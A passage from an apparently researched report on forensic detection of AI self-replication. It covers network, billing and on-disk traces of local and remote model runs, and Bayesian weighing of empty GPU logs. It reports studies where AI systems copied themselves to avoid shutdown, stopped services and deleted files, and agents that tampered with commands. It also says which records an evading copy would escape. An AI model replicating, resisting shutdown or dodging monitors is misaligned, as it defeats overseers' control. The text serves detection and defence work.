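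Before connecting, a machine usually uses a name server to translate the service's name into a network address. If the name server belongs to the organisation, the organisation may have a log of these lookups. If the machine uses an encrypted lookup service elsewhere, the lookup appears on the local network only as a connection to that service. The log can help identify the service when many websites share one address. But it can't give the number of requests, because a machine stores the address for a while and can send hundreds of requests after one lookup, including many over a single connection.

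A call to an AI provider means little on an office network where half the staff use such services, but it is much more suspicious on a database server that has no need for a language model.

#### How much traffic and how large a bill

An agent that calls a remote model can upload far more than it downloads, which is unusual because people browsing the web mostly download. Suppose the agent does the task from the CPU comparison, reading 200,000 tokens and writing 100,000 over 300 steps. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to its history. If the harness sends the whole history every time, the requests grow from under 1,000 tokens to almost 300,000 and add up to about 45 million. At four bytes per token, the machine uploads about 180 megabytes and downloads 0.4 megabytes of text, plus some formatting.

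The 180 megabytes are a high estimate because many harnesses shorten the history. If the provider stores the history between requests, the upload falls below one megabyte. Even the high estimate is only 1/300 the size of Qwen3.6-27B's weights, so an investigator can't use a data-transfer limit designed for stolen weights to find an agent's API calls.

The bill also grows with the repeated text. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the task would cost about $91, including $90 for reading. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. A private customer would probably notice this charge, but a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on the same service might not. As with cloud accounts, the bill may also go to the victim of a theft. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using any API keys it found on infected machines,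 but they note that a future worm could use them.

#### Matching the times

A machine running an agent sends a request to the model, waits for the answer, runs a command and sends the next request. This can go on all night, with pauses that depend on how long the answers are and how long the commands take to run. Customer-service bots and automatic coding tools work in the same way, so this pattern alone doesn't identify a copied agent.

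The evidence is much stronger when two independent records agree. Suppose a suspect machine ran 300 commands in one night, and the provider's log shows an answer sent to the same account one or two seconds before each command. That pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Before comparing the times, the investigator has to check how far the two clocks differ.

### What the provider can settle

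The provider of a closed model on a commercial API can usually determine whether the suspect agent used the model. The model runs only on servers that the provider or its partners control, so every request passes through their systems. The provider can search for the API key found on the suspect machine, or for the machine's address during the hours in question. A match would establish which model answered, when, and which account paid.

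The account's owner can often see the account's usage directly. An outsider usually can't, and should first ask the provider to preserve its records, because the provider may delete the text of requests after a few weeks. For some business customers, it may not store the text at all. In either case, it may still have the times and token counts.

A provider's search that finds nothing is strong evidence against the claim only if it covered the right accounts, addresses and dates. Some closed models are also available through large cloud companies, which may keep separate logs. Dozens of companies may offer an open-weight model, and the investigator would have to ask each of them.

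If the model is privately hosted, there is no commercial provider to ask. The agent may call a company's internal model server, a rented machine or a compromised GPU server like those in the worm study. The investigator can find that host's address in the connection records, and its GPU telemetry then becomes relevant. High GPU memory use proves little if the server always keeps a model loaded for other users. Bursts of GPU activity that coincide with the suspect machine's requests are more informative, and a request log on the server would be better still.

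The address may also belong to a relay that only passes requests on. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents relayed some of their outside traffic through a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company. The owner of a relay can truthfully report that no model ever ran on it. The investigator then needs the relay's connection records to find out where the requests went next.

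## Traces a run leaves on the machine apart from GPU records

Running a model requires a weight file, a program to load it, memory, processor time and input text. Each can leave traces on the machine, even if it has no GPU. Some traces, such as the weight file, can last for years but prove little, since the file may never have been run. Others, such as hundreds of gigabytes of occupied memory, are better evidence but disappear when the program stops.

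Most of the published tests cover llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, which all use the same file format. Ollama and LM Studio are easier to use than llama.cpp. Ollama is a model server that downloads models and runs them on request, and LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window.

*LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) sorts such programs by the job they do. A backend runtime such as Ollama downloads models and runs them. A client interface such as Chatbox provides the chat window and sends the user's text to a backend. An integrated platform such as LM Studio does both. A backend generally doesn't keep the conversation, so the client stores it and resends it with every request. A copied agent usually has no chat window, so an investigator should look for its conversation in the files of its agent harness.

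### What a weight file proves

Every GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF", so an investigator can search a complete copy of the disk for them and find models in unexpected folders or under unexpected names. The file's header gives the model's architecture, quantisation and vocabulary. If the alleged copy has 27 billion parameters and the only model on the disk has 8 billion, the file doesn't support the claim. Weights in other formats, such as safetensors, need a separate search.

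A hash identifies the file more exactly. Ollama names each part of a model after its hash and keeps a manifest, a small file that lists the parts. Investigators can compare these hashes with those in public model collections, as Jeong and colleagues point out. A match with a public model identifies the model, but thousands of other machines may hold the same file. A match with an unreleased model would be far stronger evidence, because no copy should exist outside the developer's systems.

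Download records can outlast the weights. LM Studio keeps the web address, size and hash of each downloaded model in a separate file, which remains when the user deletes the model. Ollama's server log also lists downloads.

All of this supports only the first stage of a replication claim, that somebody or something copied the files. Binalyze's *AI Models*, the documentation for a forensic tool that lists local models on Linux machines, states, "Presence of a model is not proof it was executed". The tool records each model's name, revision, size, hash and, where available, timestamps. It also records whether the hash was read from a manifest or calculated from the file. A manifest can describe a file that is incomplete or no longer there, so only a calculated hash confirms what is on the disk. The tool doesn't collect the weight files, so an investigator who wants to compare the weights has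 to save them separately.

Weights found on a disk may never have run. The download may have failed halfway, the machine may have too little memory, or the file may be part of a backup. In Palisade's tests, most of the models that Claude Opus 4.5 copied never answered. A missing weight file doesn't prove that no model ran, because somebody may have deleted it or kept it on an external drive.

### When the program started

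The program's files show only that somebody installed it. To show that it ran, an investigator needs a record written by the operating system, a security tool or the program itself.

Windows creates Prefetch files to speed up later starts of a program, though Windows servers often don't create them. A Prefetch file for Ollama or LM Studio shows that the program ran, usually with the times of its most recent starts. The Application Compatibility Cache, another Windows record, is weaker evidence because it can list programs that nobody ran. Both records survive a reboot.

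The shell history, which lists the commands a user typed, can be the most useful file after a llama.cpp run. The command that started the engine contains the path of the weight file and sometimes the first prompt. But a shell normally saves only commands from interactive sessions. An agent that starts a model server through its harness will usually leave no entry, so an empty shell history is weak evidence against a replication claim.

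Many companies use security tools that log every process start, with its time, user account and parent process (the program that started it). The parent process can show whether a person or an agent harness started the model. A copy that keeps working after a reboot needs something to restart it, such as a system service or a scheduled task, and that entry has to be on the disk. If somebody alleges that a copy survived several reboots but the disk contains no such entry, a person or another copy would have had to restart it each time.

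A start record doesn't show that the program loaded a model. LM Studio may only have opened its window, and Ollama can run in the background for months without a model in memory. Ollama's server log is better evidence because it records when the server loaded a model, with the file's path and name, and lists each request with its time, duration, success and sender's address. These entries are evidence that the weights were in memory and that the model answered. If the sender's address belongs to another machine, the model was serving a program on that machine.

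An investigator can also check how long each logged request took against the machine's speed. At 5 tokens per second, an 8-billion-parameter model needs more than two minutes to write 500 words. If the log shows that the only successful request took three seconds, the model didn't write a long report in response.

### Memory, disk reads and processor load

A program that has a model loaded occupies an unusual amount of main memory. The amount a program occupies at a given moment is its resident memory, and when llama.cpp maps a weight file into memory, the parts it has read count towards that amount. A CPU-only copy of Kimi-K2.5 would need more than 500 gigabytes, and few other programs use that much. The program's resident memory falls to zero when it ends.

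After a run, the operating system may keep the weight file's contents in its file cache until it needs the space. If a 19-gigabyte weight file is in the cache, something has read or written it since the last reboot. That could have been a model server, the download that put the file on the machine, a backup or a virus scan. Computing the file's hash also reads the whole file, so the investigator has to check the cache first.

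Loading also causes a burst of disk reads about as large as the file. A 19-gigabyte file takes about 4 seconds to read at 5 gigabytes per second, or about two minutes from a hard disk that reads 150 megabytes per second. The operating system counts these reads but normally resets the count at each reboot. Many solid-state drives also keep a lifetime total, which survives reboots and deletion. A single load is too small to stand out in that total, but streaming a model's weights from disk can stand out. The 1,400 terabytes of reads in the earlier example are probably far more than a laptop's drive reads in its whole life.

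While the model generates text, it keeps its assigned processor cores almost fully busy. The cores spend much of that time waiting for memory, but the operating system counts the waiting as work. The agent task used for comparison earlier took 2 to 20 hours on a CPU. A monitoring system that takes one reading per minute would take 120 to 1,200 readings in that time, so it would almost certainly record the run. An agent's load would drop between answers, while its commands run.

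Power readings can show the same thing. If a server draws 200 watts more than when idle, it uses an extra 4 kilowatt-hours in 20 hours. Many servers have a separate management chip that measures power, and data centres often measure it for each rack. These readings may exist even if nobody monitored the operating system. But processor load and power show only that the machine worked hard, as it also would when compiling software or encoding video.

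A model server also listens on a network port, an address where a program accepts connections. By default, the port is often open only to programs on the same machine. It closes when the server stops, so a later examination will find evidence of it only if a network scan or security tool recorded it. An interactive llama.cpp session doesn't need a port.

A local model doesn't need the internet to answer. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, monitored 205 Ollama sessions and saw no outgoing connections from them. A lack of recorded network traffic is therefore no reason to doubt that a model ran locally, although commands run by an agent may cause some.

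### Prompts and answers on the disk

The text that a model read and wrote is the most direct evidence that it answered requests. How much of that text remains depends mainly on the program that ran the model.

In one forensic experiment, LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp each ran on Windows 11 and on Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux. This made six virtual machines. The procedure on each was as follows:

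1. Make a complete disk image of the clean machine.
2. Install the program, download a model and run a fixed script of ten prompts. Some were simple questions, some asked for program code, and some contained unusual keywords that would be easy to find later.
3. Capture the machine's memory during the chat, and use system monitoring tools to log which files the program reads and writes.
4. Shut the machine down normally, make a second disk image and compare it with the first.

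LM Studio kept all ten prompts and all ten answers on both systems, in ordinary text files with times, settings and the model's name. Ollama kept a history of all prompts typed at its command line, but no answers. That history contained no text from requests sent through its API, which an agent harness would normally use. With llama.cpp, the shell history contained prompts included in the start command, but prompts typed during an interactive session left nothing on the disk.

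An agent could therefore have sent thousands of requests without adding a line to Ollama's prompt history. The server log would still record the requests, and might include their text if detailed logging was on. LM Studio keeps a separate history of API requests, including those from scripts, so an investigator should check it even if the chat folder is empty.

The experiment covered personal computers, not servers or cloud machines, and assumed that nobody with special skill tried to hide the run. The recovery figures come from disks examined after a single session, so they don't show how much would remain after months of use.

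The choice of llama.cpp is, by itself, weak evidence of intent to conceal the run. It leaves the fewest traces of the three, but it is also an ordinary choice for a server, and an agent has no use for LM Studio's chat window.

### What remains after deletion

Jeong and colleagues tested deletion more systematically, but only on Windows 11. They first carried out each type of action at least 50 times in each of six programs, in varying order, and checked which files changed. They then wrote LangurTrace, a free tool that collects the relevant files, extracts the useful entries and produces a readable report. The tool found everything the user had not deleted. The table shows how many deleted items it could still recover. For downloads, it recovered the record of the download, not necessarily the weights.

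| Program | Model downloads | Chats | Uploaded files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| Chatbox | – | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| LM Studio | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Msty | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Jan | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 | – |
| GPT4All | 0 of 5 | 0 of 50 | – |

The differences come from how each program is built. Jan writes whole conversations to a detailed log, which remains after the user deletes a chat. Chatbox backs up its main file at irregular intervals, so a deleted chat survives only if a backup included it. Download records survive best overall, so an investigator can often show that a model was once on a machine but not what anyone did with it.

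LM Studio's deleted chats may still be recoverable despite the zeros, because Jeong and colleagues didn't examine earlier disk snapshots or memory, or search unused disk space for the contents of deleted files. The ten-prompt experiment gave more reason to expect recovery, because the regular structure of LM Studio's chat files makes them easy to recognise in unused space. Recovery still depends on luck, since new files can overwrite the old contents and solid-state drives often clear deleted data soon after deletion.

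Both investigations report that Ollama's prompt history leaves out answers and API requests. Jeong and colleagues give the history little weight because most people use Ollama through another program, while the write-up of the ten-prompt experiment presents it as a major find. Jeong and colleagues' view fits a replication claim better, since a harness would also use the API and its requests would be missing from the history.

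### Text left in memory

If the program is still running, its memory may contain text that never reached the disk. Ibrahim and colleagues put a random identifier into each prompt, searched the model server's memory after it answered, and found 13 or 14 copies of each prompt. After twelve users had sent requests one after another, text from 11 of them was still in memory. The server copies a prompt several times as it processes the request, and later releases that memory without overwriting it.

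A run can still leave traces in main memory when part of the model is on a GPU. With a 9-billion-parameter model split between GPU and CPU, the researchers found nine matches in main memory after the first request, and again after ten idle seconds. After the server stopped, they found none in the memory regions they examined.

An investigator who finds a suspect model running should capture the memory before stopping the program. Disconnecting the machine from the network first limits what the copy can do during the capture. The capture may contain the weights, or the part of them in main memory, which the investigator can compare with the alleged original. After a reboot, only the memory contents that the operating system had moved to disk remain.

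Ibrahim and colleagues' disk results are consistent with the other tests. They found prompts in LM Studio's default log days later, but none in Ollama's files. They also found that a setting controls whether LM Studio writes prompts to this log, so an investigator has to check it before treating an empty log as a sign that nobody used the model.

### The agent's own files

A model server's records can show that a model answered, but not what the agent did with the answer, which the harness may record. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness that many people use as a personal assistant. They installed it on a Debian Linux virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, and compared disk images from before and after each action.

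The session transcripts were the richest source. They contain the messages to and from the model, every tool the agent used, and the results. The entry for a command can include its text, output, duration and exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. These records are evidence of the fifth stage, actions taken. OpenClaw also records which model and provider each session used, which helps settle whether the model was local or remote. Separate files list the agent's scheduled tasks and when they ran, so they can show that the agent kept working over days.

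When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from the index, but the file stays on the disk. Each time the program starts, however, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. An investigator who restarts a suspect agent to see what it does could destroy this evidence, and should copy the disk first. The logs record tool use independently of the transcript, so if a command appears only in the log, somebody may have altered the transcript.

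Gruber and Hilgert also found that the same request doesn't always leave the same traces. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a text file that it reads regularly. One missing file is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't act. Settings, credentials and folder structure were the same every time, so they are a better place to start a search.

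These findings don't apply to every harness. Gruber and Hilgert note that other researchers recovered no structured records of tool use in an earlier study of AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents. A small harness written for a single purpose might keep no transcript.

### Live monitoring and later examination

Suppose a copy ran for 20 hours on a CPU server and an investigator arrives ten days later, after a reboot. The run would have used hundreds of gigabytes of memory and kept processor cores busy, but the investigator can see this only if a monitoring system stored it. The table shows what the machine itself would keep. The last column assumes that somebody deleted the model or the conversation but not the other records.

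| Trace | Stage it supports | After the program ends | After a reboot | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file, header and hash | Files copied | Stays | Stays | Sometimes recoverable |
| Download record | Files copied | Stays | Stays | Often stays |
| Program files | Weak evidence that the process started | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Prefetch, shell history, security logs | Process started | Stay | Stay | Usually stay |
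| Listening port | Process started | Lost | Lost | Unaffected while the program runs |
| Resident memory | Weights loaded | Lost | Lost | Unaffected while the program runs |
| File cache | Weak evidence that weights loaded | May stay for a while | Lost | Usually lost |
| Disk reads | Weak evidence that weights loaded | Totals stay | Only the drive's lifetime total stays | Totals stay |
| Ollama server log | Weights loaded, requests answered | Stays | Stays | Stays |
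| Processor load and power | Weak evidence that requests were answered | Lost unless recorded | Lost unless recorded | Recorded readings stay |
| Chat files | Requests answered | Stay | Stay | Depends on the program |
| Text in memory | Requests answered | Mostly lost | Lost, except parts moved to disk | May stay while the program runs |
| Harness transcript | Actions taken | Stays | Stays | OpenClaw keeps a renamed file |
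| Scheduled task or service | Persistence over time | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Live monitoring can also catch the first stage. Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* describes a rule that detects new model files on Windows machines by their file type and reports them. An alert stored on a central system remains there even if somebody deletes the file minutes later. The alert also gives a reliable time, whereas a file's own timestamps can carry over from the machine it was copied from.

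As with GPU telemetry, the investigator has to establish when each tool began recording on the suspect machine.

### Innocent causes of the same traces

Every trace in the table can have an ordinary explanation. The most common is probably an employee who runs a local model for work or out of curiosity. Splunk's *Suspicious Local LLM Frameworks* treats this as a security problem called shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the employer's approval. The employee's model would produce a weight file, records of the program starting, processor load and an open port, just as a replica would.

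A model file doesn't show that anyone chose to download a model, because LM Studio comes with a small GGUF model for searching documents, and other programs may fetch models in the background. Model servers open to the internet aren't rare. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 publicly reachable Ollama servers and 1,221 running llama.cpp. There is no reason to think that more than a tiny fraction of these, if any, are replicas.

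Context usually shows which of the two explanations is right. If an employee was logged in, the model was started from that person's account during working hours, and the prompts are about spreadsheets, the employee probably ran it. Asking them may settle the matter in minutes. The case for a replica is much stronger if the weights arrived from the original model's machine, an agent harness started the server seconds later, and the harness files contain the original agent's instructions and memory.

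A replication test can leave the same traces as a real incident. A research team that studies self-replication will have weights, harnesses and prompts that tell a model to copy itself, all on machines the team uses legitimately. The investigator should ask for the team's test schedule and compare it with the times in the logs.

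## How much a missing GPU record counts against a claim of replication

An empty GPU log counts against a claim of replication to the degree that a running copy would have appeared in it. The empty log is strong evidence that no copy ran if a copy would almost certainly have been logged, but it is no evidence if the copy would have left no entry there anyway. Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, warn that the common saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can mislead in forensic science, where an examiner has looked for a trace and failed to find it.

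An essay on the site Read the Sequences explains why an empty record is usually at least weak evidence against a claim. Confidence in a claim before a search is a weighted average of the confidence one would have after finding something and after finding nothing. If finding something would raise confidence, finding nothing has to lower it. So if 54 unexplained gigabytes in a GPU log would support a replication claim, their absence is some evidence against it.

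People seem to apply this rule fairly well when they know how good the search was. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* describes simulated trials in which a test found no gunshot residue on a defendant accused of firing a gun. Undergraduate juries were less likely to convict when the test had a high chance of detecting residue than when it had a low one.

A missing GPU record counts against a claim of replication only if somebody looked for one. *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of…’* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes negative evidence, where an examiner looked and found nothing, from missing evidence, where nobody looked or nobody reported the result. A GPU log that covers the alleged hours and contains nothing unusual is negative evidence. If nobody kept a log, the evidence is missing, and its absence should not change how likely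 we think the claim is.

### Bayes' rule with odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is simplest to apply using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11.

odds after the search = odds before the search × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(empty record if a copy ran) ÷ P(empty record if no copy ran)

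P stands for probability. A record is "empty" here if the investigator can explain all the GPU use in it, since a busy server's log always contains something. A ratio of 1 leaves belief in the claim unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Taroni and colleagues calculate the likelihood ratio for a case in which a woman says that a man attacked her and that she spat on his T-shirt several times. The man says he has never met her. The police arrest him 20 minutes later in the same T-shirt, and the laboratory finds only his own DNA on it. If she spat on him, then her DNA didn't transfer or the laboratory missed it, and the shirt also had nobody else's DNA on it. If she didn't, only the absence of other people's DNA needs explaining. That absence is equally probable on both accounts and cancels out, so the likelihood ratio is the probability that the laboratory would find none of her DNA if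 she had spat on him.

For a GPU record, the ratio is likewise roughly the chance that a copy ran without leaving an entry. But a copy could have run in several ways, and the chance differs greatly between them. The investigator therefore has to add up the routes:

P(empty record if a copy ran) = sum over all routes of (share × miss rate)

A route's share is the probability that a copy, if one ran, used that route. Its miss rate is the probability that the GPU record would contain no sign of such a run.

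### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company suspects that a copy of one of its models ran somewhere last month. It keeps GPU telemetry for its own servers, and the record is empty.

| Route | Share | Miss rate | Share × miss rate | Share after the empty record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU covered by the record | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 5% |
| Split between GPU and main memory | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 11% |
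| CPU only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 42% |
| Machine outside the record | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 42% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.475 | 100% |

The miss rate of 0.5 for a split model is based on the assumption that the company has readings only for each card as a whole, so the investigator could mistake the copy's low readings for those of an ordinary program. The rate would be much lower if the company had a complete list of GPU processes.

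If no copy ran, the record would probably be empty too, but some other program might have used a GPU in a way that nobody can explain. The example puts the chance of an empty record at 0.98 in that case. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The likelihood ratio is 0.475 ÷ 0.98 = 0.48.
2. A prior of 10%, meaning the belief before the search, corresponds to odds of 0.11.
3. The new odds are 0.11 × 0.48 = 0.054.
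4. Converted back, this is a probability of 0.054 ÷ 1.054, or about 5%.

The empty record halves belief in the claim, which is useful but far from a refutation. (Strictly, an unexplained program could also appear when a copy ran on a CPU or elsewhere. Allowing for that changes the ratio from 0.485 to 0.475, which makes no difference with guesses this rough.)

An unexplained entry would have changed belief much more. The probability of finding one is 0.525 if a copy ran and 0.02 if none did, a ratio of about 26, so it would have raised the probability that a copy ran from 10% to 74%. Before the search, however, the company had only a 7% chance of finding such an entry.

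The last column of the table shows where to look next. If a copy did run, there is now an 84% chance that it ran on a CPU or on a machine outside the record, so better GPU monitoring would have helped very little. Even a miss rate of zero for both GPU routes would have lowered the probability that a copy ran only to 4.3%, instead of 5.1%.

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* recommends a similar use of missing evidence. Brewer objects that the probabilistic rule fits poorly in sciences of the distant past, where researchers rarely expect to find evidence even for true claims. Brewer argues that researchers can justifiably appeal to absent evidence because doing so helps them investigate the additional assumptions connected to a claim. The objection doesn't undermine the calculation, which already gives little weight to the absence of evidence that nobody expected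 to find. But it is a good reason to report the remaining routes along with the final percentage.

#### A claim about one server

Suppose the claim is that the copy ran on one particular GPU server that the record covers. The investigator assigns a share of 0.95 to an ordinary GPU run and 0.05 to a CPU run. The sum is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, and the likelihood ratio is 0.10. The investigator's belief in the claim falls from 10% to about 1%.

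The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) gives an example scale for describing such ratios in words. It calls a ratio between 2 and 10 weak support and one between 10 and 100 moderate support. For ratios below 1, it uses the inverse. The inverse of 0.48 is about 2, so the record in the company-wide example gives weak support to the view that no copy ran. For the single server, the inverse is about 10, on the border between weak and moderate support.

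### Where the numbers come from

An investigator can measure how often the recorder misses a GPU run. When examiners rarely meet a type of trace, ENFSI suggests simulations designed for the specific case. Here, the investigator could run a model of the same size on the server 20 times, for about as long as the alleged run, and count how many runs appear in the record. If all 20 appear, the true miss rate is probably below 14%, because a recorder with a higher rate would catch all 20 less than 5% of the time. With a miss rate of 14% instead of 5%, belief in the single-server claim would fall to 2% instead of 1%. The tests also have to match the conditions of the alleged run. If that run was last month and somebody has repaired the recorder since, the tests are weak evidence of the miss rate at the time.

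Nobody can measure the share of replications that take each route by counting cases, because there is no collection of confirmed replications outside experiments. The investigator has to estimate the shares from what the model needs, which machines it could reach and how it allegedly got there. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, allows experts to use probabilities based on experience but tells them to make that basis clear. ENFSI recommends trying different values to see how much they change the result.

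The prior of 10% is another judgement, and must come from evidence other than the GPU record. Instructions can make a large difference. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers told a system to keep itself running during an upgrade that would shut it down permanently. The system copied itself to another machine, although nobody had told it to replicate. A log containing such an instruction would justify a higher prior than a rumour on social media.

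Investigators should estimate all of these numbers, at least to the nearest power of ten, before they open the GPU log. Someone who doubts the claim and already knows the log is empty may be tempted to decide that it would certainly have shown a copy. If the investigator has already seen the log, ENFSI suggests that a colleague who hasn't seen it could make the assessment.

### What changes the answer

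The table applies the same calculation to five situations. The miss rates are the same as before except in the third row, and all the numbers are again illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of an empty record if a copy ran | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from 10% | Belief, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide claim | 0.475 | 0.48 | 5% | 33% |
| One GPU server covered by the record | 0.0975 | 0.10 | 1% | 9% |
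| Company-wide claim, short run, half of the logs lost | 0.7375 | 0.75 | 8% | 43% |
| Model too large for any GPU in the company | 0.85 | 0.87 | 9% | 46% |
| A copy "somewhere on the internet" | 0.9475 | 0.97 | 10% | 49% |

#### Gaps in the logs

In the third row, the company has lost half of its GPU data for the month, and the alleged run lasted only a few minutes, so the run had an even chance of falling in a gap. The miss rate for an ordinary GPU run rises from 0.05 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the rate for a split run rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The empty record is therefore only slight evidence against the claim. If the copy had allegedly run all month, the gaps would hardly matter, because the surviving data would still cover two weeks of the run.

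#### Model size and memory

A model too large for any of the company's GPUs can't have run on a single GPU, which is the best-monitored route. The fourth row therefore gives that route a share of zero, a split run 0.3, a CPU run 0.4 and a machine outside the record 0.3. An empty GPU record is weaker evidence against a claim that a huge model replicated than against the same claim about a small one, even though an investigator might expect a huge model to be easier to find on a GPU.

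Too little main memory has the opposite effect. Suppose no machine in the company-wide example has enough main memory to run the model on its CPU. The CPU route accounted for 2 of the original 10 percentage points, so removing it lowers the prior to about 8%. The empty GPU record then lowers it to 3% instead of 5%. Comparing the model's size with the hardware inventory can therefore be nearly as informative as reading a month of GPU logs, and often takes only a few minutes.

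#### How specific the claim is

A claim that names a machine, a time and a model is the easiest to test, because the investigator can work out what the record should contain. If the claim is only that a copy is "somewhere on the internet", the probability that it runs on a monitored GPU is perhaps 0.05, so a company's own records hardly affect how likely the claim is. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to tell whoever requested an examination if the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 whatever they found. An investigator could likewise explain, before anyone searches the logs, that the logs can't settle the question.

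Anyone claiming replication also has to specify the stage, because an empty GPU record is no evidence against a claim that weight files were copied or that an agent is calling a remote model.

How much a missing record counts also depends on what the two sides disagree about. In a second case from Taroni and colleagues, both sides accept that somebody spat on the woman but disagree about whether it was the accused man. Finding only her own DNA on her T-shirt is equally surprising whether he or someone else did it, so the ratio is 1. Similarly, suppose both sides agree that a model answered requests on a server last Tuesday but disagree about whether it was a replica or an employee's chatbot of the same size. An empty GPU record suggests that the model ran on the CPU or that the recorder failed, but it doesn't favour either side.

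The answer changes if the record contains evidence for another explanation. In another version of the case, the laboratory finds a stranger's DNA on the woman's T-shirt, which supports the man's account because the stranger may be the attacker. Similarly, if the server's GPU log for that Tuesday contains a single unexplained program, and it used only 5 gigabytes, it becomes more likely that an employee ran a small model and less likely that a 54-gigabyte replica ran.

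### Why several empty records may count as one

An investigator with several empty records can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the records are independent. This means that if the investigator already knew whether a copy ran, finding one record empty would not make another more likely to be empty.

Two GPU records fail this test. Suppose the company has a second GPU record with the same miss rates as the one in the company-wide example. Multiplying the ratios gives 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23 and lowers belief from 10% to 2.5%. But if the copy ran on a CPU, both records would be empty for the same reason. The investigator has to multiply the miss rates within each route and only then add up the routes:

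- GPU covered by the records: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.001
- Split between GPU and main memory: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025
- CPU only: 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2
- Machine outside the records: 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2

The sum, 0.426, is the chance that both records are empty if a copy ran. If no copy ran, that chance is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96. The ratio of the two is 0.44, which lowers the probability that a copy ran to 4.7%. The second record accounts for less than half a percentage point of the drop.

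Even this calculation assumes that the two recorders fail independently. NVIDIA's standard monitoring program and its data-centre tool both get their readings through the same driver. If one fault or one deletion emptied both records, the second empty record adds no further evidence against the claim of replication.

A record of a different kind helps more. Suppose the company also logged processor load on all its servers and found nothing unexplained. An investigator might put the chance that this log misses a copy at 0.9 for an ordinary GPU run, 0.1 for a split run, 0.05 for a CPU run and 1 for a run on a machine elsewhere. Combining these with the GPU record's miss rates and summing over the routes gives a chance of about 0.24 that both records would be empty if a copy ran. Many innocent programs cause unexplained processor load, so the chance that both would be empty if no copy ran might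 be 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88. The ratio of the two chances is 0.27, which lowers the investigator's belief that a copy ran from 10% to 2.9%.

If a copy is running, it is probably on machines outside the company. Another search inside the company would therefore reveal little, so the investigator should turn to network records, cloud bills or the provider of the suspected server. The Forensic Science Regulator cautions that combining evidence is not straightforward, even for experts who do it regularly in court cases.

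### Could the model have avoided the record?

An empty GPU record still counts against the claim if the model was trying to avoid detection, but it counts for less, because such a model would be less likely to use a monitored GPU. The investigator should change the route shares to reflect this. With shares of 0.1 for a monitored GPU, 0.1 for a split run, 0.35 for a CPU and 0.45 for a machine elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is 0.87, and belief in the claim falls only from 10% to 9%.

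The objection also has some empirical support. METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident had tampered with commands. That is much less than moving to unmonitored hardware and staying there, but it means the possibility of a model interfering with records is not purely theoretical.

But a copy would behave this way only if it knew about the monitoring, had access to a suitable unmonitored machine, and chose that machine over a faster one. If the investigator thinks one copy in five would do so, the chance of an empty record is 0.2 × 0.855 + 0.8 × 0.475 = 0.55. The ratio is 0.56, and belief falls to about 6%, close to the original 5%. To dismiss the empty record entirely, somebody would have to show that this particular copy was likely to avoid the monitoring.

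Taroni and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a suspect is known to have changed his T-shirt immediately after the alleged attack. The lack of the victim's DNA on the new shirt is therefore uninformative. If he had only possibly changed it, the lack of DNA would be weaker evidence but still informative. For a GPU record, the equivalent of the known change would be a system log showing that the monitoring service was stopped shortly before the alleged run. That log entry would also be a lead to whoever or whatever stopped the service.

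Avoiding the GPU record has drawbacks, such as slower text generation on a CPU or the rent for a server, and it moves the evidence to other places. The systems that Pan and colleagues tested stopped other services that occupied the network ports a replica needed, and they deleted files on the target machine when the disk was too full. Nobody had told these systems to stay hidden, so a more careful one might avoid such disruption. But an owner whose services stop and whose files disappear has reason to investigate, even without a GPU record.

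#### A claim that survives every search

The objection becomes a problem when somebody repeats it after every search. If the GPU log is empty, they say the copy must have used a CPU. If the CPU log is also empty, they say it must have run on a rented server. If the network records then show no transfer, they say the model must have sent its weights too slowly for anyone to notice.

ENFSI warns against changing a claim to fit a result. In its example, a suspect allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects to find many fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes, but finds only two, both matching the same pane. It would be misleading to drop the original claim and ask only whether those two fragments came from the window. The examiner has to consider the small number of fragments, and the lack of any from the other pane, when assessing the claim that the suspect broke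 the window. Likewise, an empty log for a GPU server counts against the claim that a copy ran on that server, even if somebody later proposes another machine.

Dividing the claim into versions makes the effect visible. Suppose that 9 of the original 10 percentage points belong to ordinary copies, which leave traces somewhere, and 1 belongs to a copy that leaves no trace in any record. After a thorough search, only a hundredth of the probability of an ordinary copy remains:

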